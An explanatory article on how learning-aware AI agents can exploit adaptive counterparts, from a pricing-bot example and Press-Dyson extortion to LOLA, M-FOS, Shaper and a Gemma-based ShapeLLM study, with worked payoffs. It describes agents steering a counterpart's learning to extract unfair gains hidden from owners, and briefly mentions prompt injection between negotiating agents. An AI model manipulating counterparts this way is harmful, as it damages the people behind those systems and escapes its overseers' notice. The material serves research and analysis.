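# How learning-aware AI agents could exploit weaker adaptive AI systems

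## What does it mean for one AI agent to exploit another's learning?

Companies have begun to let AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, do some of their buying and selling. The payments trade publication PYMNTS reports in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) that agents already negotiate terms and close deals at scale. One side's agent may be more capable than the other's. Suppose a manufacturer buys one component a day through an agent built on one of the strongest language models, and the supplier uses a small pricing bot that raises its price after a sale and lowers it after a refusal.

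*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses bots of roughly this type as rivals for language models in a simulated market. Each bot opens at $3 above cost. It raises its margin by $0.50 to $1.50 after a win and cuts it by $0.25 to $0.75 after a loss, but never goes below $1 above cost. The raises are larger than the cuts so that a rival cannot trivially exploit the bot by underbidding it once.

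If the supplier follows that rule with the average steps (up $1, down $0.50), and each component is worth $10 more to the manufacturer than it costs the supplier, the outcome depends on how the manufacturer's agent buys. An agent that buys whenever the price is no more than the component is worth to the manufacturer drives the supplier's margin from $3 to $10 by the eighth day. After that it buys every third day, at a price that leaves it no gain. Over thirty days the supplier earns $122 and the manufacturer gains $28. If the agent instead refuses for the first four days and then buys only when the margin is back at $1, it makes nine purchases over the same period, which gain the manufacturer $81 and earn the supplier $9.

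The fair comparison for the supplier's bot is a frozen copy, which is the same bot with adaptation switched off. The frozen copy would have kept its price at $3, sold every day and earned $90, because a buyer gains nothing by refusing a price that never changes. So the supplier earned less because of the adaptation it had installed to increase its earnings.

An adaptive counterpart is any system that changes its behaviour in response to the agent it deals with. A naive learner is an adaptive counterpart that improves its own payoff while treating the other party as a fixed part of its environment. A learning-aware agent takes into account how its actions change what the counterpart learns. Opponent shaping means using that knowledge to choose actions that steer what the counterpart does later.

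This kind of exploitation predates language models. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) analysed it for online advertising, where the same buyer may face the same automated seller thousands of times a day. The seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, one whose revenue per round ends up as good as that of the best single price in hindsight. If the buyer accepts any price below the item's value, the seller learns to charge nearly the full value. But if the buyer accepts only prices below some tiny amount, the seller learns that higher prices bring in nothing and offers tiny ones on nearly all rounds. The no-regret guarantee still holds, because the tiny price is the best one given how this buyer behaves. A seller that learns faster also lowers its price faster. The buyer must go without the item while the price falls, so the strategy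 doesn't work for a buyer who badly wants the item today.

### Where the adaptation happens

A pricing bot adapts by changing one stored number, but a language model can adapt in two places. The difference between those places matters for nearly all the evidence in this field.

In-context adaptation is a change of behaviour within one interaction, caused by the history the model has read, with no change to its weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) describes language-model sellers in these terms, with policies that are fixed at deployment but respond to the history of play, so prices can still change. In-weight learning is a change of behaviour made by updating the weights between interactions, as when a company retrains its sales assistant on last month's conversations. In-context adaptation takes a few messages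 and usually disappears when the conversation ends, whereas in-weight learning is slow but lasting.

Both can make a system exploitable. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that learning to adapt well within a single game made small networks exploitable by other agents.

Adapting to another agent is a separate ability from reasoning about how that agent adapts. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. Standard pricing algorithms respond to rivals only by applying a fixed statistical rule to their own past payoffs. A language-model agent can also form a hypothesis about how a rival will react, and it may pass up a profitable price cut today because it expects the cut to lower the rival's prices tomorrow. The language-model agents in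 the paper also profited from undercutting slower learners.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the theory uses a much smaller game than a market. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, at the same time, to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the agent's payoff listed first:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
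| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the behaviour that earns the most against a fixed behaviour of the other player. In a single round, the best response is always to defect, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each earns 1, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

Repeating the game changes this, because a player can base its next move on the previous round. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against tit-for-tat, each defection that wins 5 is followed by a defection in return, so over a long game the best response is to cooperate every time, and both players average 3. Tit-for-tat also guarantees that the two players' long-run averages are equal, whatever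 the other player does, and for decades people used it to argue that fair play wins.

### Extortion, with one example worked through

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that tit-for-tat belongs to a larger family of strategies, most of which are not fair. A player in this family looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on which of the four possible outcomes occurred. With the right four probabilities, it can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. In extortion, this relation favors the player who enforces it. Each player's gain is its score above 1, the payoff of mutual defection. An extorting agent with factor 3 makes sure that its own gain is three times the counterpart's. Both gains grow when the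 counterpart cooperates more, so the counterpart does best by cooperating fully, and the agent keeps the larger share of the combined gain.

For the payoffs above, the probabilities of cooperating after the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD (the agent's own move first) are

1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0

where χ is the extortion factor and φ sets how sharply the agent reacts. With χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 the formula gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is tit-for-tat. With χ = 3, φ can be anything above 0 and up to 1/13. The midpoint, 1/26, gives Press and Dyson's example: **11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0**. After mutual cooperation the agent usually cooperates again, but not always. After mutual defection it never makes the first move.

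Suppose a counterpart cooperates at random in a fixed share of rounds, and the agent cooperates in a share *a* of rounds.

If the counterpart never cooperates, only CD and DD can occur. The agent cooperates half the time after CD and never after DD, so play soon reaches DD and stays there. Both players average 1.00.

*The counterpart always cooperates.* Only CC and DC can occur. In the long run the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates must reproduce itself:

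a = a × 11/13 + (1 − a) × 7/26, which gives a = 7/11.

The agent and its counterpart both cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11, and in the other 4 the agent defects while the counterpart cooperates. The agent averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11 ≈ 3.73 points per round, and the counterpart averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11 = 21/11 ≈ 1.91.

*The counterpart cooperates half the time.* All four outcomes occur. After a round in which it cooperated, the agent cooperates again with probability 11/13 or 1/2, each half the time. After a round in which it defected, the probability is 7/26 or 0:

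a = a × 35/52 + (1 − a) × 7/52, which gives a = 7/24.

Of the 48 rounds, 7 are CC, 7 are CD, 17 are DC and 17 are DD. The agent averages (21 + 0 + 85 + 17)/48 = 2.56 per round, and the counterpart averages (21 + 35 + 0 + 17)/48 = 1.52.

In all three cases the agent's gain above 1 is three times the counterpart's (0 and 0, 1.56 and 0.52, 2.73 and 0.91). The ratio holds because, over a long game, the agent must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. It switches to defecting with probability 4/26 after CC and 13/26 after CD, and back to cooperating with probability 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD. The agent's gain minus three times the counterpart's is −4 for CC, −13 for CD, +7 for DC and 0 for DD. These values are 26 times the switching probabilities, with a minus sign for switches to defecting. Since the switches balance out, this quantity averages zero whatever pattern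 of moves the counterpart tries. Press and Dyson show that the counterpart cannot escape by using a longer memory or by changing strategy from move to move.

The next table compares the extorting agent with two simpler partners, tit-for-tat and an agent that always defects. Each cell gives the agent's average, followed by the counterpart's.

| Counterpart cooperates | Extorting agent | Tit-for-tat | Always defects |
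|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of rounds | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 50% of rounds | 2.56, 1.52 | 2.25, 2.25 | 3.00, 0.50 |
| 100% of rounds | 3.73, 1.91 | 3.00, 3.00 | 5.00, 0.00 |

A counterpart that starts at the top of the extortion column and looks for ways to raise its own score moves down the column. Its average rises at every step, from 1.00 to 1.91, but ends well short of the 3 that the same willingness to cooperate would have earned from a fair partner. An owner who read only the counterpart's log would see steady improvement and have no reason to complain.

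The last column shows what the agent gives up by extorting. Against a full cooperator whose behaviour never changed, always defecting would earn 5 per round, while extortion would earn only 3.73. But an adaptive counterpart learns to stop cooperating with a constant defector, which reduces the agent's payoff from 5 to 1. The extorting agent gives up 1.27 per round to preserve the counterpart's incentive to cooperate. This makes extortion a case of opponent shaping, even though the agent is only four fixed probabilities and does no learning or modelling during play. Only the person or training process that chose those probabilities needs to take the counterpart's learning into account.

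There is a limit to how much the agent can gain. A factor of 5 raises its best score to 3.94 and leaves the counterpart with 1.59. As the factor grows without bound, the agent's best score approaches 13/3, about 4.33, and the counterpart's falls towards 1, where it would have no reason to cooperate.

Whether a learner reaches the bottom of the column is a separate question. Press and Dyson ran simulations with factor 5 in which the counterpart adjusted all four of its own probabilities in small steps, each of which raised its own score. Every run ended at the maximum for both players, but they did not prove that this must happen. They called such a counterpart an "evolutionary player", a name that the game theorists Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak disputed in Press and Dyson's Edge discussion (2012), *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"*.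 Sigmund and Nowak wrote that evolution needs a population, and these players only adapt. They also pointed out that extortion defeats itself once it spreads, because two players who each insist on the larger share both gain nothing. Both objections are consistent with the case considered here, in which one agent faces one adapting system.

A counterpart that understands it is being exploited can punish the agent by refusing to cooperate, at a cost to both sides, in the hope that the agent will settle for less. A naive learner does not consider this. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with extorting or generous strategies. The extortioners outscored every one of their human opponents but earned less than the generous strategies did, because people held back full cooperation even at their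 own expense. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result, with extortion earning more than generosity when the games were long enough and the subjects knew that they faced a computer. A plausible explanation is that people punish when doing so might change their opponent's behavior, and a program with fixed probabilities will not change.

### What extortion is not

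People use "exploitation" to mean several things. A supplier would experience them in much the same way, as a bad month, but they work differently, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

Near-total exploitation leaves the counterpart with less than the payoff of mutual defection, which is 1 here. Extortion cannot do this because it holds the two players' payoffs in a fixed relation. If the counterpart averaged less than 1, the agent would too, yet every outcome in the payoff table gives the two players a total of at least 2. To push an adapting counterpart below 1, the agent has to use some flaw in the way the counterpart adapts, such as slowness. Suppose a counterpart settles on cooperation after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, and the agent then defects. If the counterpart takes more than twenty rounds to react, its average over all the rounds is below 1.

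In the pricing example, the exploited seller can end up either better or worse off than if it had made no deal. Ahmed and colleagues' bot has a price floor of $1 above cost, so even its worst month beats having no customer. The seller that Amin and colleagues describe has no floor, and its revenue can fall almost to nothing. If each unit also cost that seller something to produce, it would do better to stop trading. An owner who compares a seller's earnings with no deal at all would then switch off the second seller and keep the first.

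An agent can outbargain an opponent that does not adapt. It may judge more accurately what an item is worth, open with a better offer, or not get tired. In Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents traded employees' belongings, the stronger models got better prices in some comparisons and the people who lost out did not always notice, as Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) reported. This advantage may be unfair, but it does not show that one agent steered another's learning. Testing against a frozen copy of the opponent, which can no longer learn, separates the two cases. A better bargainer should do about as well against the copy, but an agent that refuses offers for four days to shift a bot's price gains nothing if the price cannot move.

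Prompt injection is a security failure in which one party hides a command in text that the other party's model will read, and the model obeys it as though its owner had written it. Prothom Alo's *মানুষের মতো দর–কষাকষি করতে এআই এজেন্টকে প্রশিক্ষণ দিচ্ছে অ্যানথ্রপিক*, a Bengali-language news report, describes a study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which agents could use such injections to mislead others and extract private information. A model that falls for an injection stops pursuing its owner's interest, whereas an extorted agent still pursues that interest and responds correctly to the partner it faces. A filter for hostile commands would find none in the purchasing agent's messages, which for the first four days consist of the word "no".

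## How does an agent learn to exploit a counterpart that adapts during the interaction?

Press and Dyson derived extortion strategies algebraically, and anyone can program an agent with the four probabilities that define one. Learning such a strategy from experience is harder. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent does more of whatever earned it reward, produces naive learners, and two of them in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up always defecting. To learn extortion, an agent's training has to give it credit for how its moves change the other player's later behaviour.

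Most of the experiments below use a simpler payoff table than the one with 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Here cooperating always costs a player 1 and always gives the other player 2, which makes extortion easy to write down. Suppose an agent cooperates only as repayment. After each cooperative move by the counterpart it cooperates with probability *r*, and after each defection it defects. If the counterpart cooperates in a share *y* of the rounds, the agent cooperates in a share *ry*, and over a long game

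agent's average = 2y − ry = (2 − r)y

counterpart's average = 2ry − y = (2r − 1)y.

With r = 1, the agent plays tit-for-tat and both sides earn the same. With r = 5/7, the agent earns three times as much as the counterpart, however the counterpart plays. If the counterpart always cooperates, the agent earns 1.29 and the counterpart earns 0.43. Below r = 1/2, the counterpart loses by cooperating and does better to stop, so the agent earns most with r just above 1/2.

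### From one update ahead to a hundred

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed what the agent tries to improve. A naive learner adjusts its strategy θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ is the other agent's strategy. Their method, LOLA, raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the return after the other agent has taken one naive learning step. That step depends on θ₁, so the agent can differentiate through it and calculate how a change in its own play would alter what the other agent learns. The update is

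δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ and η are the two agents' step sizes. A naive learner would use δ∇₁V₁ alone. The added term multiplies the agent's gain from a shift in the other's strategy by the agent's influence on that shift. For the repaying agent above, the naive part of the update is −y, because every repayment costs 1, so a naive learner always lowers *r*. The added part is 2η(2 − r), which is positive. The LOLA agent therefore repays more while the counterpart rarely cooperates, and may start to repay less once the counterpart cooperates often. Foerster and colleagues subtract 2 from every entry in the payoff table, as do the M-FOS experiments described next. With the 2 added back, LOLA averaged 0.72 against a naive learner's 0.46, whereas two naive learners averaged 0.01 each. LOLA looks only one update ahead, and it needs the other agent's parameters or an estimate of them. It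 also assumes that the other agent is naive, and *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because a LOLA agent expects to shape others without having to adapt to being shaped.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that doesn't use derivatives of the counterpart's learning rule. It treats a whole repeated game as a single move in a longer game. After each repeated game, the counterpart updates its strategy by its own rule, and a small neural network chooses the agent's strategy for the next one. Lu and colleagues trained the network by trial and error on the total return over 100 of these updates. The network never receives the counterpart's learning rule, although in the prisoner's dilemma it does receive the counterpart's current strategy. M-FOS averaged 1.49 against a naive learner, which averaged −0.14, less than the learner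 would have earned by defecting in every round.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) presents one of these runs as a case study. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperates reliably, then alternates between something close to extortion and outright defection. The learner's responses swing back and forth too. Because the learner adjusts in small steps, it keeps cooperating for a while each time M-FOS turns to defection, and this lag took the learner's average below 0.

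To see how much M-FOS could still gain against a counterpart that didn't lag, Lu and colleagues built one that observes M-FOS's next strategy in advance and takes a thousand learning steps to find its best reply. M-FOS still averaged 1.29, which is what the repaying agent with r = 5/7 earns from a full cooperator. When one side of this game averages 1.29, the other can average at most 0.42. So a counterpart that adapts quickly can still lose, though it loses less than a slow one.

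These results depend on the training method more than is apparent from the headline scores. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, and reported the better result for each opponent. The genetic version scored 1.26 against the naive learner's 0.31, which is well short of total exploitation. Against LOLA, the genetic version won 1.27 to −0.09, while the PPO version drew.

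### A network that adapts within one game

Every counterpart described so far changes its parameters between games, so an agent has to plan across many games to shape it. Weis and colleagues at Google instead had the counterpart learn within a single game of 100 rounds. They chose that length because it was long enough for their small networks to play much as they would in an endless game.

Their agents are sequence models, networks that read a history item by item and predict or choose what comes next. Each agent is a very small network, a gated recurrent unit, that compresses the history into a list of 128 numbers and updates the list after each round using the moves and payoffs. Its weights stay the same throughout the game, so it adapts in context, and anything it has learned about the opponent is stored in those 128 numbers.

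The opponents that produced the adaptation were much simpler. Each one consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew all five at random between 0 and 1 for each opponent. The agent is not told which opponent it faces, so it can only find out from the moves.

Defection is the best response to most of these opponents. Each opponent settles at one rate of cooperation if the agent always cooperates and at another if the agent always defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 per round, and the opponent's cooperation raises it by 2, so always cooperating beats always defecting only if it raises the opponent's rate by more than 50 percentage points. This happens with about 7% of random opponents. Against others, more selective patterns, such as cooperating only after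 certain outcomes, can beat always defecting. To get the best result against each opponent, an agent therefore has to estimate how strongly that opponent reciprocates and act on the estimate before the 100 rounds run out.

The training method in the main experiments, predictive policy improvement (PPI), builds these two abilities separately. The network first learns to predict moves and payoffs in 200,000 games between random strategies. Each strategy is defined by five probabilities that the network isn't given, so to predict a player's next move it has to estimate them from the rounds played so far. When playing a game, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds many times before each move and shifts its choice toward the move with the higher simulated total payoff. Weis and colleagues then retrain the network on the games the agent has just played and repeat the cycle, with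 20,000 new games in each of 30 phases.

After training against the random pool alone, the agent moved quickly to the best response against each of several fixed strategies within a single game. The experiment was repeated with 10 random seeds. The same happened when Weis and colleagues trained a similar network with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses no simulation during play. Both networks learned a learning rule during training, stored in their weights, without anyone programming it.

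However, each opponent's probabilities in the pool are set before the game starts, and no opponent chooses them based on how the adapter will react. The adapter therefore treats an extorting agent with r = 5/7 as another opponent with fixed probabilities that usually repays cooperation, and the best response to such an opponent is to cooperate.

### Training a second agent to extort the adapter

Weis and colleagues then fixed the adapter's weights and trained a new agent against it alone. The adapter started every game with an empty history but still adapted within each game. The new agent's only goal was its own payoff.

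The agent learned to extort the adapter, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms and keeping the larger share of the reward, again over 10 seeds. The agent scored about 0.9 per round, far above the 0 of mutual defection but a little below the 1 that each of two steady cooperators would earn. The evidence of exploitation is how the two agents split the gains, since the score alone would not show it.

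The exploitation is harsher in the A2C version, where a new A2C agent trained against the A2C adapter earned about 1.25 per round over 5 seeds. When one player averages 1.25 in this game, the other can average at most 0.5. The A2C agent's curve within a game is irregular, and Weis and colleagues think it learned a complicated adversarial strategy. The PPI agent's curve looks more like regular extortion.

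They give two possible reasons for the gap between 0.9 and 1.25: the PPI adapter may be harder to exploit, or A2C may have found a better exploiter. The experiment cannot separate the two, because each exploiter faced an adapter trained by its own method. Planning horizons may also matter. The PPI agent simulates only 15 rounds ahead, whereas the A2C agent's training discounts future payoffs by 1% per round, so a payoff 50 rounds later still counts for about 60% of its value. This would make it easier under A2C to learn a strategy that gives something up early to gain much later.

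Weis and colleagues then trained two extorting agents against each other, which pushed both toward cooperation, though the A2C pairs sometimes fell back into defection.

### Why the exploit needs two speeds

The new agent in this experiment is a plain reward maximiser. Its algorithm does not refer to the counterpart's learning, and nobody told it that the counterpart adapts. It still ended up behaving as a learning-aware agent, because the counterpart learns fast and the new agent's weights change slowly.

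Suppose training slightly raises the repaying agent's *r*. Each extra repayment immediately lowers the agent's score by 1, and the gain comes some rounds later, once the adapter has seen enough repayments to start cooperating more. Training scores the agent on its total over the game, which includes both the loss and the gain, so the update keeps the higher *r* whenever the gain is larger. If the counterpart instead changes only between games, the loss falls in one game and the gain in a later one. A learner that scores each game separately then counts only the loss and lowers *r* to 0. Two naive learners playing each other both do this, and they finish at about 0.01 each.

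The exploiter has to be scored over a period longer than the counterpart takes to adapt. Lu and colleagues did this by scoring it over 100 games. Weis and colleagues instead made the counterpart adapt within a single game, and ordinary reinforcement learning was then enough to train the exploiter.

The exploiter also has to learn slowly, over many games, and the adapter has to start each game in the same state. At the PPI settings, training runs for 30 phases of 20,000 games, or 600,000 games in total. The exploiter keeps what worked in its weights from game to game, while the adapter starts from scratch each time and has at most 100 rounds to learn about the exploiter.

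An exploiter can use this imbalance to learn how rarely it can repay cooperation before the adapter stops cooperating. Suppose the adapter tries to judge whether *r* is above 1/2, the level below which it loses by cooperating. After 25 cooperative moves, its estimate of *r* still has a standard error of about 0.1, so it cannot reliably tell r = 0.45 from r = 0.55. An exploiter with hundreds of thousands of practice games can learn at which values of *r* in this uncertain range the adapter keeps cooperating. The A2C result would fit this explanation, but Weis and colleagues do not report that their agents did exactly this.

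The exploit requires both the counterpart's fast adaptation during the interaction and the new agent's slower learning through weight updates. If the counterpart were a copy that did not adapt, the new agent would learn the best response to a fixed strategy and could not steer it. If the new agent's own weights stayed at their random starting values, it could not learn the exploit.

### Whether a model with fixed weights could do it by reasoning

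Companies usually deploy language models with fixed weights, but an agent can carry out an extortion strategy it has already learned without changing its weights. The agent that Weis and colleagues trained would keep extorting if they fixed its weights too.

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, built an agent called Shaper that makes this separation explicit. Shaper plays a series of games, called a trial, against a counterpart that updates its parameters after every game. Shaper's own weights change only when the trial ends. Within the trial, it responds to the counterpart's learning only through memory, which its recurrent network carries from one game to the next. Khan and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to explain why memory matters. An agent that cannot change its behaviour during a trial has to play all three moves equally often,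 because the counterpart will learn to beat any other pattern. An agent with memory can watch the counterpart learn and choose moves that beat what it will play next. In a grid-world version of matching pennies, a game that one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, Shaper averaged 0.14 against a naive learner over 100 seeds, while an earlier method without such memory averaged 0.00.

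So a model with fixed weights can shape a learner, but Shaper got its weights from many practice trials against learners of this kind. A language model that works out a strategy on the spot has had no such practice, and whether it can succeed depends a lot on the counterpart. The supplier's pricing bot is easy to exploit because it follows a simple formula, and one refusal and one purchase are enough to reveal both of its price steps. The adapter of Weis and colleagues has no such formula. Its next move depends on 128 numbers that the other side cannot see, so an agent without practice games would have to test the adapter's reactions during the real game.

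A reasoning model might not need to know the adapter's internals, though. Extortion with *r* a little above 1/2 works in principle against anything that seeks its best response, and the strategy was published in 2012. A model that knows the literature and recognises the situation could play it, but would still have to keep accepting early losses without any reward signal that the plan is working.

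There is little evidence on whether agents can learn to exploit a counterpart by reasoning during play. Neither Weis and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues tested a language model. The PPI agents come closest to this, since they simulate 15 rounds before each move, but the simulation has little effect on which move they choose. At the published setting, a simulated total 10 points higher raises a move's odds by only about 10%. Most of the extortion must therefore have come from retraining the weights on earlier games. The A2C agent, which simulated nothing, scored higher. The language-model sellers studied by Bichler and colleagues do reason about their rivals during play, but their profits can come from better pricing as well as from steering those rivals. In the shaping experiment with language models that Weis and colleagues cite, the shaping agent again learned through reinforcement learning.

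### Limits of the small-game results

Weis and colleagues got their result with a network of 128 hidden units in one game with two actions. Both players see every move and every payoff, and the payoffs never change. Neither player can leave, as a supplier with other customers could. The exploiter was also tested against the same adapter it trained against, so the result does not show that its strategy would work on a different one.

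Results in larger games are mixed. Khan and colleagues tested shaping in grid worlds where cooperating means moving around and collecting the right items over many steps. In their grid-world prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its naive counterpart earned 21.5. The split was nearly even, and both did much better than two naive learners playing each other. The better of the two M-FOS versions earned only 15.5, while its counterpart earned 23.9. Shaper exploited its counterpart heavily in a simpler coin-collecting game, by 4.6 to −3.4. But an agent without memory did even better there, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the game is a poor test because simple strategies can win it. Extortion as clear as that in the small prisoner's dilemma has not yet appeared in these larger environments.

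The other constraint is the amount of practice required. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* points out that M-FOS needs many training episodes, and raises the problem of running them where a failed episode does real damage, as in driving. A competitor also would not let its private purchasing agent be used for 600,000 practice negotiations. An off-the-shelf assistant is more exposed because, as long as its vendor doesn't change the weights, anyone with access can start as many new conversations as they like, and each time face a system that adapts in the same way and has no memory of the previous attempt.

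## Can a language model exploit another that is retrained on their interactions?

If a vendor retrains its assistant on past conversations, each customer affects how the assistant treats later customers, and a customer's agent could try to control that effect. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether one language model can learn to shape another's learning in this way. The paper describes itself as the first study of opponent shaping with language models.

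### How ShapeLLM works

Segura and colleagues had two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, play repeated games against each other. Each copy read the payoffs in its prompt and answered with a single token, a letter that stood for a move. Both copies learned through PPO, the standard algorithm that Lu and colleagues also used for M-FOS.

The timing of the updates follows Khan and colleagues. One copy, a naive learner, updates its weights after every 20-round game to raise its score within a game. The other copy, the shaper, updates only after each trial of five games, to raise its total score over the trial.

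The shaper also needs some memory of how the learner is changing. Khan and colleagues' Shaper kept that memory in a recurrent network, which Gemma does not have. Segura and colleagues' method, ShapeLLM, instead puts a running count of each of the four possible outcomes since the trial began in the shaper's prompt. The count stays about the same length however long the trial lasts. The shaper also sees what both players did in the last round, which is the only history the learner gets. Neither player has access to the other's weights.

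The exploitation experiments used three games. In matching pennies, the shaper takes the side that wins when the two choices match. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The payoffs are as follows, with the shaper's first:

| Game (first move / second move) | Both play the first | Shaper first, learner second | Shaper second, learner first | Both play the second |
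|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Matching pennies (heads / tails) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Chicken (swerve / go straight) | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

The next table gives the average payoffs per round after training, over five runs (ten for two naive learners in chicken).

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
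|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

### A learner that earns less than mutual defection

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. The two scores therefore determine how often each side cooperated. If the shaper cooperates in a share *a* of the rounds and the learner in a share *y*, then

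shaper's average = 1 − a + 3y = 3.96

learner's average = 1 − y + 3a = 0.10

which gives a ≈ 0.03 and y ≈ 0.998. The learner cooperated in nearly every round with a partner that almost never did. If it had defected in every round, it would have earned at least 1, whatever the shaper did.

Extortion never takes a learner below the payoff of mutual defection. With these payoffs, an agent that reciprocates cooperation with probability *r* has to keep *r* above 1/3 for cooperating to benefit the learner, which limits the agent's own payoff to 3.67 against a full cooperator. The shaper earned more than that because it reciprocated only about 3% of the learner's cooperation, and the learner kept cooperating even though it would have done better by defecting.

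The course of training suggests how this happened. The shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. Next it held its cooperation steady, which Segura and colleagues interpret as keeping the learner cooperative. Finally it slowly reduced its cooperation until it was taking nearly everything.

The learner probably did not react in the last phase because it had almost stopped trying anything but cooperation. At 99.8% cooperation, it defected about once in 400 moves. Each update uses 100 moves, so most updates contained no defection, and PPO can only reinforce moves that the model makes. The learner would have needed to defect by chance several times to learn that defecting now earned a higher reward. It would have learned more easily from an abrupt change in the shaper's play if it had still been varying its own.

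A side experiment in the paper supports this explanation. When Segura and colleagues listed the two moves in reverse order in the prompt, both models began by cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs neither changed its behaviour. After they added a reward for varied play that shrank during training, the shaper earned 3.99 to its opponent's 0.02.

It is less clear how long the exploitation would last. Segura and colleagues lengthened the test games from 20 rounds to 50 and 100, and the scores stayed at 3.97 and 0.09. But longer games don't show what would happen with more retraining. After enough updates, a few chance defections could start the learner back towards mutual defection, as happened with two naive learners.

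### Were the learners steered, or just easy to beat?

A small model may cooperate with a constant defector because it plays badly. Comparing the learner with a frozen copy would show how much of the shaper's score came from steering, and the paper contains most of the numbers needed.

Segura and colleagues tested three learners with different starting tendencies to cooperate. They produced these by changing the letters that stood for the two moves, because Gemma favours some letters over others. With H for cooperate and K for defect, the untrained model cooperated between 60% and 89% of the time, depending on the previous outcome. With I and X, it cooperated between 12% and 75% of the time. The target rates were 75%, 50% and 25%, but the closest letter pairs gave averages of 75%, 66% and 33% over the five prompts a learner can meet.

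The H/K model was easy to beat without any steering. An agent that always defected would have earned about 3.6 per round against a frozen copy of it. After a round in which the agent defects, the copy cooperates 89% of the time if it cooperated in that round and 68% of the time if it defected, so it would have cooperated in about 86% of rounds. The shaper earned 3.99, only modestly more.

An agent that always defected would have earned at most about 2.5 against a frozen copy of the I/X model. The shaper earned 3.98, and the learner ended with 0.07. The learner cooperated about a third of the time at first and came to cooperate in nearly every round, although its partner cooperated in only about 2% of rounds. This is the paper's best evidence of steering, because a frozen copy could not have become so cooperative. In the training curves, the shaper cooperated for longer against learners that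 started out less cooperative and cut its cooperation faster against more cooperative ones.

The scores in the other two games have different explanations. In chicken, a learner facing an opponent that never swerves earns 1 by swerving and −5 by going straight, so its score of 1.01 comes from a best response, and further learning would not improve it. When two naive learners play each other, one also ends up swerving while the other goes straight, and each gets the better role in half of the runs. The shaper stopped swerving early in training and got the better role almost every time.

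The score of 0.99 in matching pennies means that the shaper won about 99.5% of the rounds, half of them on heads and half on tails. The learner must therefore have played in an almost perfectly predictable way, for example by switching sides after every round. But for this game Segura and colleagues had cut the learner's learning rate, the size of each update, to a tenth of its usual value. At the usual rate, two naive learners had settled into fixed patterns instead of playing at random as theory predicts. The learner's rate was therefore less than half the shaper's, whereas in the main experiments on the other two games it was ten times the shaper's. A learner that could correct itself faster might not have lost so badly.

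### What the learner could not see

After each round, the learner's prompt contains the payoffs and the last pair of moves. If the learner cooperated and the shaper defected, the prompt is the same whether this has happened once or nineteen times in a row. The learner therefore can't see that the shaper used to reciprocate half of its cooperative moves and now reciprocates one in thirty. It starts each game with no record of earlier games except the changes that training made to its weights.

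The shaper's running count does contain that information. After three games, it might show that the learner cooperated in all 60 rounds and the shaper in only two. The total number of outcomes also shows how far the trial has gone, so the shaper could cooperate early and defect later.

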